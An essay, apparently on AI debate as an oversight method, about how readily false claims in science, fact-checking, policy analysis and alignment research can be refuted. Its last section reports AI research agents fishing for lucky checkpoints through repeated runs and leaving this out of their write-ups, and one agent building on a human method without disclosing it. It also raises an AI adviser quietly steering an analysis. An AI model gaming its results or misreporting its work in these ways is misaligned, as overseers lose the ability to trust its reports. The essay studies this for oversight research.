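Misreported results are easy to refute for anyone who has the data. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) mentions Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper on debt and economic growth, which left out some data because of a spreadsheet error. A critic needs the spreadsheet to point to the missing rows, because the published result alone may look normal. SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers checked published findings in the social and behavioural sciences, found data available for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*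 (2026).

An adviser who says that no study shows harm can dismiss a contrary study as too small or badly run, and the debate then turns to what counts as showing harm. The claim can also be true but misleading if nobody has looked for harm. The honest debater's best reply is then to ask how many studies have looked for it.

Some false claims in a field's literature go uncorrected for years even though anyone could refute them. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes cancer research papers which state that a DNA sequence targets a particular human gene, or that it targets none. If the statement is wrong, the experiments in the paper are worthless. Jennifer Byrne, a professor of molecular oncology, found hundreds of false statements in published papers by looking up such sequences in BLAST, a public search tool. She did not need to run any experiments to refute them.

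The claim about coffee is harder. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 100 of 1,000 other people, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer whether or not they drink coffee. Then 46 of the coffee drinkers and 19 of the others get lung cancer. If the researchers recorded who smoked, the honest debater can show the judge the cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers in each group, and the apparent effect of coffee disappears. If they didn't, the honest debater can only say that smoking might explain the difference. The adviser can answer that it might not, and somebody has to collect new data to find out.

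Even the four percentages refute only the adviser's argument. Coffee might still have a small effect that this comparison is too crude to detect. It's easier to see in mathematics that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

### One wrong sign

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an internal AI model, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

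A critic could write this refutation on one line, however long the manuscripts were. A judge would need to understand that line and see that the rest of the argument depends on the error. Seeing this can be harder than understanding the line, because many errors turn out not to matter. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs in the first few days, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI withdrew only three of the 17 manuscripts with known problems.

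The withdrawals also don't show that the theorems are false, since someone may yet prove them another way. An adviser who relied on the first manuscript would be wrong to say that it proved the theorem, but might still be right that the theorem is true.

We can't treat three in 722, or 17 in 722, as the error rate, because they count only the problems people had noticed by 10 October. Many of the results leave little room for a wrong sign, though. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A critic of these results would have to look for a difference between the problem and its Lean translation, and could refute a bad translation by quoting the two side by side.

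The same release also contained many new refutations, with Leech and colleagues classing 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. Before the model found these counterexamples, the false conjectures were in a similar position to the false step in the RSA-2048 example, because a refutation existed but nobody could produce it. Some of these refutations are long, because confirming that a counterexample works can take a long proof.

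### Collections of errors that somebody located

SPOT is probably the largest relevant collection of real scientific mistakes with known locations. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a test of whether AI models can find errors in papers. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers. Son and colleagues took them from authors' explanations for withdrawing papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work.

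| Type of error | Number | What a critic could show the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation or proof | 37 | The faulty step |
| Duplicated or manipulated figure | 27 | The images side by side |
| Numbers that disagree within the paper | 18 | Both numbers |
| Misused statistics | 4 | The test or value, and why it is wrong |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | 3 | The label and the correct name |
| Flawed experimental setup | 2 | The missing control or the misreported procedure |

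All 91 errors are tied to a specific place in a paper because Son and colleagues required it. They kept an error only if a comment identified a particular section, figure, equation or table, a reader could see the problem without other papers, data or code, and the paper's authors had admitted it. With these criteria, the share would have been 100% even if most scientific errors could not be tied to a specific place.

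The counts by type don't show how often each type of error naturally occurs either. Duplicated figures initially dominated the collection, so Son and colleagues removed many of them. Flawed setups are probably rare in it because authors seldom concede that a whole experiment was badly designed, and the flaw often lies in something the paper leaves out.

Son and colleagues had 27,233 error reports that identified a specific place, and 273 after they removed the reports that needed outside material and the papers published too early. They don't give a count for each step, so we can't tell how many reports needed something beyond the paper.

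As with the mathematics manuscripts, most of the paper is often still valid when somebody can locate an error in it. Authors published corrections for 59 of the 91 errors and retracted the paper for the other 32.

AI models have missed many of these errors. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of them in 2025. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the equation and proof errors in the mathematics and computer science papers, but these are only a subset of the errors, and the grading was different. Every error the models missed has a short refutation, so a critic's failure to object is poor evidence that a claim is sound.

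For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead planted many of the errors, assembling five datasets of long answers to difficult questions, some correct and some flawed. Three of the datasets tie errors to a numbered step or a sentence. For one of these three, experts in biology, chemistry and physics reviewed wrong AI-written solutions to 191 questions and revised most of the solutions so that the mistakes might fool a non-expert with internet access. Recchia and colleagues told the experts to include a clear "first error" that other experts would agree on, so these errors also had to have a location.

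Even when an AI model received both the correct and the flawed solution to each of the 191 questions, labelled as such, it identified the same first error as the expert only 73.8% of the time. On 95 problems in mathematics and other technical subjects, the figure was 92.6%. In medicine, where the errors were an AI model's own rather than planted, a clinician's account of what was wrong with an answer matched the reference account only 34.4% of the time. Some of these clinicians may have found a different genuine error, since an answer can contain several.

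Another dataset gives a better idea of how often one expert's objection would surprise another. AI models wrote arguments for both the right and the wrong answers to questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. At least two experts then reviewed each sentence. In surgery, at least one reviewer objected to 1,077 of the 2,383 sentences, and only one objected to 479 of these (44%). For Lojban, the share was 22%.

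This 44% doesn't measure what share of objections would fail in a debate, because the reviewers mostly worked independently. Some doctors who had overlooked a problem might have agreed once it was explained, while others would presumably have defended the sentence. Recchia and colleagues label these sentences ambiguous and exclude them when testing AI models. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes the cases in which experts might still disagree after a full exchange.

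People also find some errors more easily than others. *There must be an error here!* reports an experiment in which participants were almost 20% more likely to detect a coding error when it produced an unexpected result. A collection of errors people have found will therefore tend to leave out mistakes that led to expected results. Debate might do better, because the opponent has a reason to look for errors whether or not the result was expected.

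### Findings that fail only on new data

Some findings come from papers with no visible mistake. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) distinguishes computational reproducibility, which means that the same data and procedures give the same result, from replicability, which means that the finding holds up in a new study. An AI system with access to the data and code can check reproducibility, but checking replicability requires new data.

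SCORE researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them. The figure was 91% for papers whose authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many of the failures were therefore probably due to missing materials rather than mistakes.

Findings held up much less often when researchers tested them on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers. 49% produced a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, about 40% found no significant effect, and about 10% found a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

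We can roughly estimate how many of these failures a critic could have exposed by finding a mistake in the code. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large check of economics and political science papers that found coding errors in 25% of them, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. If 51% of findings fail on new data, then even if every paper with a coding error is among them, 26 of every 51 failures, or about half, would have no coding error to point to.

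The estimate combines different fields and years, and it assumes that every coding error ruins a finding, which is too pessimistic. Correcting that assumption would raise the share. But a critic might also point to other weaknesses, such as a missing control group, which would lower it. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a finding whose numbers are correct may still have a good chance of failing in a new study.

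Refutations of this kind may need a new study with hundreds of participants, and the number rises as the effect the adviser claims gets weaker. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of *r* at the usual 5% threshold, a simple study needs roughly (2.8/*r*)² people. The median correlation in SCORE's original studies was 0.25, which requires about 125 people. The median in the replications was 0.10, which requires about 780. Convincingly refuting an adviser who claims the smaller effect therefore takes about six times as many participants.

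A failed replication also may not show that the original finding was wrong. Tyner and colleagues point out that the replication may have been poorly designed or have differed from the original in some way that mattered. They give the example of a 2009 study that showed President Obama to its participants, and ask whether a replication should use Obama again or the current president. A liar could use any such difference to dispute a failed replication. The replication success rate also depended on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions.

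A judge can still assess a finding before the new data arrive. Two groups in SCORE asked people to predict which findings would replicate, and the best predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time. So an honest debater can often give good reasons to doubt a finding, even though they don't show that it is false. Those reasons may be enough if the judge can answer with a probability, but they are less useful if the judge has to choose between "true" and "false".

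### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 human judges heard debates about scientific claims on which many of them already had strong opinions. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false, then watched two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite answers over three rounds, asked questions, and answered again. The judges completed 448 debates and, for comparison, 448 consultancies with a single AI adviser.

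Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% of the time after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change from the Climate-Fever dataset, but only with AI models as judges.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
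| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Sceptical judges' accuracy rose by 7.0 points during debates, and mainstream judges' by 6.9. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller for sceptical judges, and wasn't statistically significant, but this is little evidence that they were less open to refutation. The difference between the groups comes almost entirely from consultancy, which made sceptical judges more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate.

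About 30% of the verdicts after a debate were still wrong. If judges had guessed on unrefutable claims and got everything else right, 60% of the claims would have been unrefutable. Rahman and colleagues chose the claims in a way that makes such a high share very unlikely.

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. GPT-4o screened them against six criteria. One required that reliable sources could verify the claim, another that a wrong version would sound plausible, and a third excluded claims whose truth might change quickly. A further selection by hand left 121 claims. The debaters also received relevant sources to cite. For nearly every false claim, the honest debater should therefore have been able to quote a published result that contradicted it.

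The consultancies provide some evidence that these arguments were persuasive. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge ended up with the right answer 74.7% of the time. In debates, where the judge also heard the other side, judges who started out wrong and very confident switched to the right answer 33.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who started out wrong with low confidence. Stubbornness probably explains part of this gap, but the claims people are confidently wrong about may also be harder to refute.

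A quotation from a journal article is also a weaker refutation than a failing input or a wrong sign. Rahman and colleagues discuss the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Suppose an adviser said the opposite. The honest debater would cite an experiment in which surgical masks did better, and the liar might cite one in which a particular cloth mask did well. The judge could confirm that both articles exist and are quoted accurately, but could not tell from this which experiment to trust. To decide that, the judge would have to follow an argument about fabrics, particle sizes and how the researchers measured leaks.

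The requirement that reliable sources could verify each claim also excluded much of what people most wanted to know at the start of the pandemic. In early 2020, governments had to decide whether to recommend masks before anyone had completed a large trial of them against COVID-19, so no one could have cited such a trial to refute an adviser who was wrong about their effect.

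## Policy analysis, fact-checks and disagreement between analysts

Fact-checkers are journalists who check public statements for organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes, and they publish an explanation with each verdict. They often have to judge a claim before anyone has collected evidence against it, as governments did with claims about masks in early 2020. Fact-checkers' articles record how each false claim was refuted, so they are the nearest thing to a direct count of how many false claims have a short refutation.

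### How fact-checkers refute false claims

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, read the articles about 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had rated false or mostly false. They set aside 25 that a text-only system couldn't handle, such as the claim that a photograph showed a newly hatched dragon. For the other 75, they recorded the main strategy the fact-checkers had used.

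| Strategy | Claims | Share | Would it work in a debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained counter-evidence | 20 | 26.7% | Yes, whatever the liar's source |
| Attacking the claim's own source or reasoning | 35 | 46.7% | If the liar names that source and has no better one |
| Showing that the source isn't credible | 14 | 18.7% | If the liar names that source and has no better one |
| Pointing out that no trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 | 6.7% | If the judge rejects claims that have no evidence |
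| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% | If the judge trusts the experts |

Self-contained counter-evidence is enough on its own to rule out a claim, regardless of who made it or why. For example, the transcript of an interview in which somebody asked Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, about the coronavirus refutes someone's claim that nobody had ever asked him about it.

The evidence needed to refute a claim isn't always short. Another claim was that illegal immigration wasn't on anybody's mind until Donald Trump raised it when he announced his run for president. If the claim is taken literally, a single earlier speech refutes it. If it means that few people were talking about illegal immigration, somebody has to count how often the subject came up before and after the announcement.

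Glockner and colleagues' main example of a claim with no self-contained counter-evidence is that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but nobody publishes an article to say that making a vaccine does not kill sharks, so a search for contrary evidence finds nothing. The fact-checkers instead asked why anyone believed the claim, and showed that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

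In a debate, the honest debater could ask how the sharks would die. If the liar mentioned squalene, the honest debater could show the judge the vaccines' ingredient lists. The lists wouldn't help if the liar hadn't given that reason, because the absence of squalene contradicts the claim only if squalene is the supposed link between the vaccines and the sharks. The liar could also reply that manufacturers may switch to squalene later, which would make the claim a forecast that today's ingredients couldn't refute.

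A claim closer to policy analysis was that 90% of rural women in Morocco, and 55% of all women there, were illiterate. There were no comparable official statistics to settle the question, so the fact-checkers could show only that the claim relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. That is a good reason not to use the figures, but it doesn't establish what the illiteracy rate was.

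### A low and a high estimate

These counts support two very different estimates of the unrefutable share, depending on what counts as a refutation.

The low estimate assumes that the liar must name a source and that the judge rejects the claim if that source fails. The first three strategies then work, which covers 69 of the 75 claims and leaves six (8%). A stricter judge could also reject the five of those six that had no trusted evidence behind them, leaving one. But the liar would then lose on those five without the honest debater having shown that anything was false.

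The high estimate assumes that only self-contained counter-evidence counts, because the liar can always abandon a discredited source and offer another reason. Under that assumption, 55 of the 75 claims (73%) are unrefutable.

With only 75 claims, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 16% for the low estimate and 62% to 82% for the high one. The choice of definition matters much more, because it changes how 49 of the claims are classified. In those cases, the fact-checkers discredited the reason for believing the claim but didn't prove the claim false.

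Which estimate is more realistic depends on how plausible the claim was initially. Before hearing about squalene, a judge might give the shark claim a one in a thousand chance of being true. Once the honest debater has answered the squalene argument, the judge returns to about one in a thousand and can safely reject the claim. But a judge who starts out thinking a new law is as likely to have raised employment as lowered it will return to 50% after the liar's argument fails. The low estimate therefore suits strange rumours, but many policy questions are closer to the high one.

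A rule that makes debaters commit to their reasons at the start, like the labels Li and colleagues require, would favour the low estimate, but some true claims would lose too. Glockner and colleagues' sample contains only false claims, so it can't show how often true claims would lose.

Both estimates are probably too low. Fact-checkers seldom publish a verdict of "false" unless they think they can support it, so the sample mostly leaves out false claims that nobody could refute. This selection isn't perfect, since Glockner and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged 11% of PolitiFact's checked claims uncheckable.

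Excluding the 25 claims, on the other hand, probably raised the estimates. Many of those claims were about images or impostor messages, and the original photograph is often enough to expose an altered one. If all 25 had self-contained refutations, the estimates would fall to 6% and 55%.

The sorting also took some judgment, because many articles use several strategies against one claim. In a pilot, two of the researchers chose the same main strategy for nine of ten claims, but ten claims are too few to show how consistent the sorting was.

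### Claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a larger dataset with a category for claims that the available evidence doesn't settle. It contains 4,568 claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions that would help to check it and answered them using a search tool restricted to web pages published before the claim. The annotator couldn't cite the fact-checking article itself. A second person, who saw only the questions and answers, then gave a verdict.

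Across the three parts of the dataset, annotators labeled about 58% of the claims as refuted and 27% as supported. They lacked enough evidence to judge about 8%, and labeled another 6.5% as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. That last category includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context, so not all the claims in it are false.

Some of the claims without enough evidence may be true. If all of them were false, they would make up about 12% of the false claims, excluding the conflicting category. This is close to the low estimate from Glockner and colleagues' sample because Schlichtkrull and colleagues record who made each claim, so an annotator can look up that person's reasons and argue against them.

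Disagreement between annotators is also informative, because the second annotator was in much the same position as a judge who sees only selected quotations. The first two verdicts differed on about 27% of the claims in the final dataset, and those claims went through a second round of work. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed after that. They also had new annotators repeat the work on 100 finished claims. The old and new verdicts matched about 71% of the time, a figure calculated from the reported kappa of 0.619 with four possible verdicts.

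Besides the persistent disagreements, Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed claims about future events and personal opinions because nobody could verify them. Policy advice consists largely of predictions about what a measure will do and judgments about whether it is worth doing, so 8% is probably too low for a policy adviser's claims.

### Many teams and one hypothesis

Policy analysts usually argue from data, and two of them can reach different conclusions from the same data without either making an obvious mistake. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) measured how much such conclusions can differ. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Every team received the same international survey data and immigration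 figures, covering up to 31 countries between 1985 and 2016.

The 71 teams that produced numerical results ran 1,253 statistical models. With each team weighted equally, about a quarter of the results showed a statistically significant negative effect of immigration on support, 16.9% showed a significant positive effect, and a little over half showed no significant effect.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) express these numbers as the change in support for social programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Support falls by about seven percentage points at the 10th percentile of the results and rises by about five at the 90th.

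The teams' written conclusions differed too. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and called it untestable with these data in 12. These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because "reject" could mean only that a team found no clear effect. Some teams also disagreed about what similar numbers meant. The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

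Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration, and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. The recorded design choices explained 2.6% of the variation in numerical results. The researchers' own characteristics, including their expertise, explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to account for much of the unexplained variation, because the organisers reran every team's code and told teams when a coding mistake had affected their results.

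Each team's result follows from its code and data, so the unexplained spread wasn't random. But no single choice had a consistent effect across teams, so a critic couldn't tell from one decision whether it had pushed a team's result too high or too low. Borjas and Breznau cite a later analysis, which found that combinations of choices explain much more of the variation than single choices do.

### Why there may be no single mistake to point to

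In an invented example, an adviser says that a minimum wage rise cut teenage employment by 3%. The result depends on four choices: which regions to compare, which years to include, whether to count part-time jobs, and whether to give large regions more weight. Each choice has two options, and experts accept both. Switching any one of the adviser's choices raises the estimate by 1.5 percentage points.

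If the honest debater persuades the judge to switch one choice, the estimated fall in employment shrinks from 3% to 1.5%, which still supports the adviser's conclusion that employment fell. Switching two choices reduces the estimate to zero, and switching all four turns it into a 3% rise. But the judge has no reason to insist on any of these changes, because the adviser's original choices were all acceptable.

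The honest debater can do better by running all 16 possible analyses. Five show a fall, six show no change, and five show a rise. A one-page table of these results refutes the claim that the data show a fall in employment, but not the claim that employment fell. The table should win the debate if the rules let the honest debater argue that the data don't settle the question, but it doesn't help if the honest debater has to argue that employment rose.

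Real analyses involve many more choices. Twenty choices with two options each produce more than a million analyses. A debater could run a random sample of them, but the liar could object that some are unreasonable, and the debaters would then have to argue about which ones to include.

A dispute about the immigration study shows that even agreeing on what counts as a mistake can be hard. Borjas and Breznau compared the teams' results with the views on immigration laws that members had given before starting work. Teams that favoured looser laws tended to find more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that favoured tougher laws found more negative ones. Certain combinations of five choices accounted for 68% of the gap between the two groups.

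Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that this result depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's coding of their variables effectively removed four teams, whose 80 results contradicted the supposed bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the four teams dropped out because the analysis compared teams within the same category of academic disciplines, and each of the four was alone in its category.

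This apparent refutation is short, and a judge could check the code to see whether the four teams had affected the estimate. However, Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, called the claim of a coding error false and saw no need to correct their conclusions. A judge would therefore also have to decide whether these categories were a mistake or a legitimate way to group the teams, which requires some knowledge of statistics and of the disciplines involved.

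Both sides also tried many alternative analyses, but these didn't settle the disagreement either. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect of ideology in 88.2% of them, using a lenient 10% threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and, according to the blog post, found a significant positive effect in only three. Both counts can be accurate because the two sides chose different sets of versions to run.

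### How common such disagreement is

The immigration question may be unusually contentious. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) selected one claim from each of 100 published studies, a more representative sample. At least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, producing 504 reanalyses in total.

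About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts often disagreed about whether an effect existed but rarely about its direction. If a liar reversed the direction of a published effect, nearly all the analyses would usually contradict them, but a liar who presented a doubtful effect as definite could cite some real analyses.

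All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. With five reanalysts per claim, we would expect only about 22 unanimous claims if each reanalysis independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. More than half of the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 80 claims.

That 20% is not a rate of unrefutable claims, because some of the original conclusions were presumably right and some of the others may have contained a mistake that a critic could identify. The sample also left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose results Aczel and colleagues couldn't reproduce by following the published method, and those may be less reliable. Policy questions usually depend on observational data, meaning data collected without running an experiment, and conclusions from observational studies held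 up less well. All the reanalysts agreed for fewer than a third of these studies, compared with nearly half of the experiments.

AI analysts vary in a similar way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, independently tested six hypotheses on the same stock market data and disagreed about as much as human teams had. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes another experiment, by Bertran and colleagues, in which 86% of the AI analysts' reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. The results of the analyses that passed still depended on the choice of model and the persona the experimenters assigned to it.

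An AI adviser could therefore steer a conclusion without doing anything a reviewer would reject. A checklist of known choices would catch only some of this steering. About a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from the analyses didn't fit their list of standard choices, and in one case a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

The same agents could help the honest debater. Finding out how much results vary used to require dozens of research teams, but a debater can now use agents to run 150 analyses and show the judge the spread. This gives the debater a short refutation of an overconfident adviser, but not of one who admits that results vary and says that one analysis is better than the rest for reasons the judge can't assess.

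### Forecasts and claims about what would have happened

Later data may refute a forecast that could not be refuted when it was made. If an adviser says that prices will rise by 5% next year and they rise by 1%, a single official figure refutes the claim. The difficulty is mostly the wait. Glockner and colleagues mention a small example from celebrity news. Fact-checkers rejected a report that Khloe Kardashian had given birth over Easter 2018, and her delivery on 12 April, about a week later, confirmed that they were right.

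A false claim can also become true over time. In a separate sample of 100 false claims, Glockner and colleagues found five that later became true. A judge needs to know the date a claim refers to, or the liar can cite evidence from a different period.

Many forecasts are too vague or too cautious for one outcome to refute. If prices fall after an adviser gave a 70% chance that they would rise, the adviser may have been unlucky. If the events to which the adviser assigns 70% really happen half the time, a simple statistical test would need roughly 45 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. An adviser on rare decisions, such as whether to join a currency union, will never make that many comparable forecasts.

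Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. "If parliament passes this law, rents will fall" is testable only if parliament passes the law. Suppose it does, and rents rise by 2%. The adviser can then say that rents would have risen by 6% without the law. This is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances, and there can be no rent data from those circumstances.

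Some claims of this kind still have short refutations. Glockner and colleagues describe a claim that President Obama's policies had forced many parts of the United States to endure rolling blackouts. The claim implies that there would have been fewer blackouts under other policies, but evidence that the blackouts had natural causes was enough to refute it. Similarly, if rents stopped rising a year before the law took effect, its defenders can't credit the law with stopping them unless they argue that landlords acted in anticipation.

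Often the best available evidence is a comparison. If rents also rose by 2% in a neighbouring region that didn't pass the law, the honest debater can argue that the law made no difference. The adviser can answer that the other region built more homes that year, and the honest debater can then propose another region or adjust for the extra homes. Each comparison requires choices like those in the minimum-wage example. Borjas and Breznau note that published estimates of how minimum wages affect employment range from strongly negative to strongly positive, even though economists have studied the question for decades.

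Later events sometimes provide a better comparison. Parliament might repeal the law, or a government might introduce it in towns chosen by lottery and use the other towns to estimate what would have happened without it. If rents then changed by the same amount in both groups, the result could be stated in one sentence and would be strong evidence against the adviser's general theory. It would not strictly refute the original claim, since the law might have worked in the earlier year for reasons that no longer applied. If a country adopts a measure everywhere at once and never repeals it, even that evidence may never become available.

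## Alignment research and claims that need new experiments to refute

Many false claims in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could be refuted by a new experiment, because researchers can usually train a model again without the method under test. Claims about a law's effects can't be tested this way, since nobody can rerun a country's history without the law. The experiments in alignment research may take weeks of computing time, though, and some require a model that doesn't exist yet.

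### Four kinds of claim

These are typical claims that an AI system might make after doing safety research.

| Claim | What would refute it, if false | Short, costly or absent? |
|---|---|---|
| This training method raises a model's honesty score from 70% to 80% | A mistake in the code or logs, or new training runs that show no gain | Short if the mistake is on record, otherwise costly |
| This safety test would have caught the problem | A model that has the problem and passes the test | Short if someone has tested such a model, otherwise costly |
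| The method will also work on stronger models | A stronger model on which it fails | Absent until such a model exists, then costly |
| This argument that a design is safe is sound | A step that doesn't follow, or a false assumption | Short for a bad step, often absent for a doubtful assumption |

A model's honesty score can rise for reasons unrelated to honesty. Someone who reads a page of the model's answers will notice if it has learned to say "I don't know" to nearly everything. But if the gain was luck, the answers may look normal, and somebody has to repeat the training several times to find out.

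The claim about a safety test is easy to check if it concerns one past incident. If a model cheated on coding tasks and the company still has a copy, running the new test on that copy might take an afternoon. But the company mainly wants to know whether the test will catch similar problems in future. To refute the claim that it will, the honest debater has to build a model that cheats in some new way and still passes the test, and may fail to build one even if such a model is possible.

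For a claim about stronger models, the honest debater can look for a trend across existing ones. If the method adds 20 points on a small model, 12 on a medium one and 5 on a large one, there is good reason to doubt it will help the next one. The liar can reply that the decline will level off. Testing the method on the next model can settle the matter, but by the time that model is ready, the company may have relied on the claim in deciding to train it.

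Conceptual arguments vary the most in how hard they are to refute. Take an argument that a system would have no reason to deceive its developers. If the argument contradicts itself, a critic can refute it by quoting the two conflicting passages. But if it rests on an assumption about how much future systems will resemble current ones, careful experts can disagree about that assumption for years.

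Flaws that an AI system has planted on purpose and claims about a model's hidden intentions are special cases, because the system may have the only information about where the evidence is.

### How people found faults in AI-written research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6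 and the other 1.

The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the model. When none of them worked, it concluded that no such signal could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy." The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection, that six failed statistics don't show that nothing would work. This objection is enough to refute the argument, but the conclusion could still be true. To refute the conclusion, someone would have to invent a working detector.

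In the personas project, an experiment overturned the main claim before the reviewers saw the paper. The agent gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and the apparent advantage of its own method disappeared. A reader of an earlier draft could have asked for this comparison but couldn't have known how it would turn out.

Kirgis and colleagues list eight main criticisms from the two reviewers. Four concern things a reader could point to in the papers: hand-picked traits, a measure that may be circular, a small training set, and a general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. The other four concern unclear writing, lack of originality and whether the results mattered, and judging them depends more on knowledge of the field or on taste.

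None of the eight faults required the reviewer to run anything. The reviewers would probably have missed any fault that only a new experiment could reveal, so this is little evidence of how common such faults are. Conference reviewers don't usually rerun experiments, and NeurIPS, whose standards these reviewers applied, doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line.

The agent's AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, made a similar comment on each of the eight points. But it mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own. So a short refutation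 was available in most of these cases, but the agents didn't recognize which objections were fatal. A debate judge could have the same trouble.

In the second case study, the most important evidence was missing from the write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with one that humans had devised, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once Epoch allowed for slower training and left out the parts that broke the task's limits.

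Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

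With access to the transcripts, an honest debater could refute the claimed gain by quoting that line and listing the runs. Without them, the debater would need compute-intensive new experiments. If scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), the best of ten runs would be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method did nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, the debater would need about eight new runs with the method and eight without it. At 100 GPU-hours each, these runs would take 1,600 GPU-hours, more than half of what each model had for the whole project.

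A developer can therefore shorten some refutations that would otherwise take a lot of work by keeping complete logs and letting the debaters quote from them. The logs also helped check claims of novelty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the best score by building on a partial copy of the human method. Its write-up didn't mention this. Owen and Bye could tell it knew the method because the logs showed that it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

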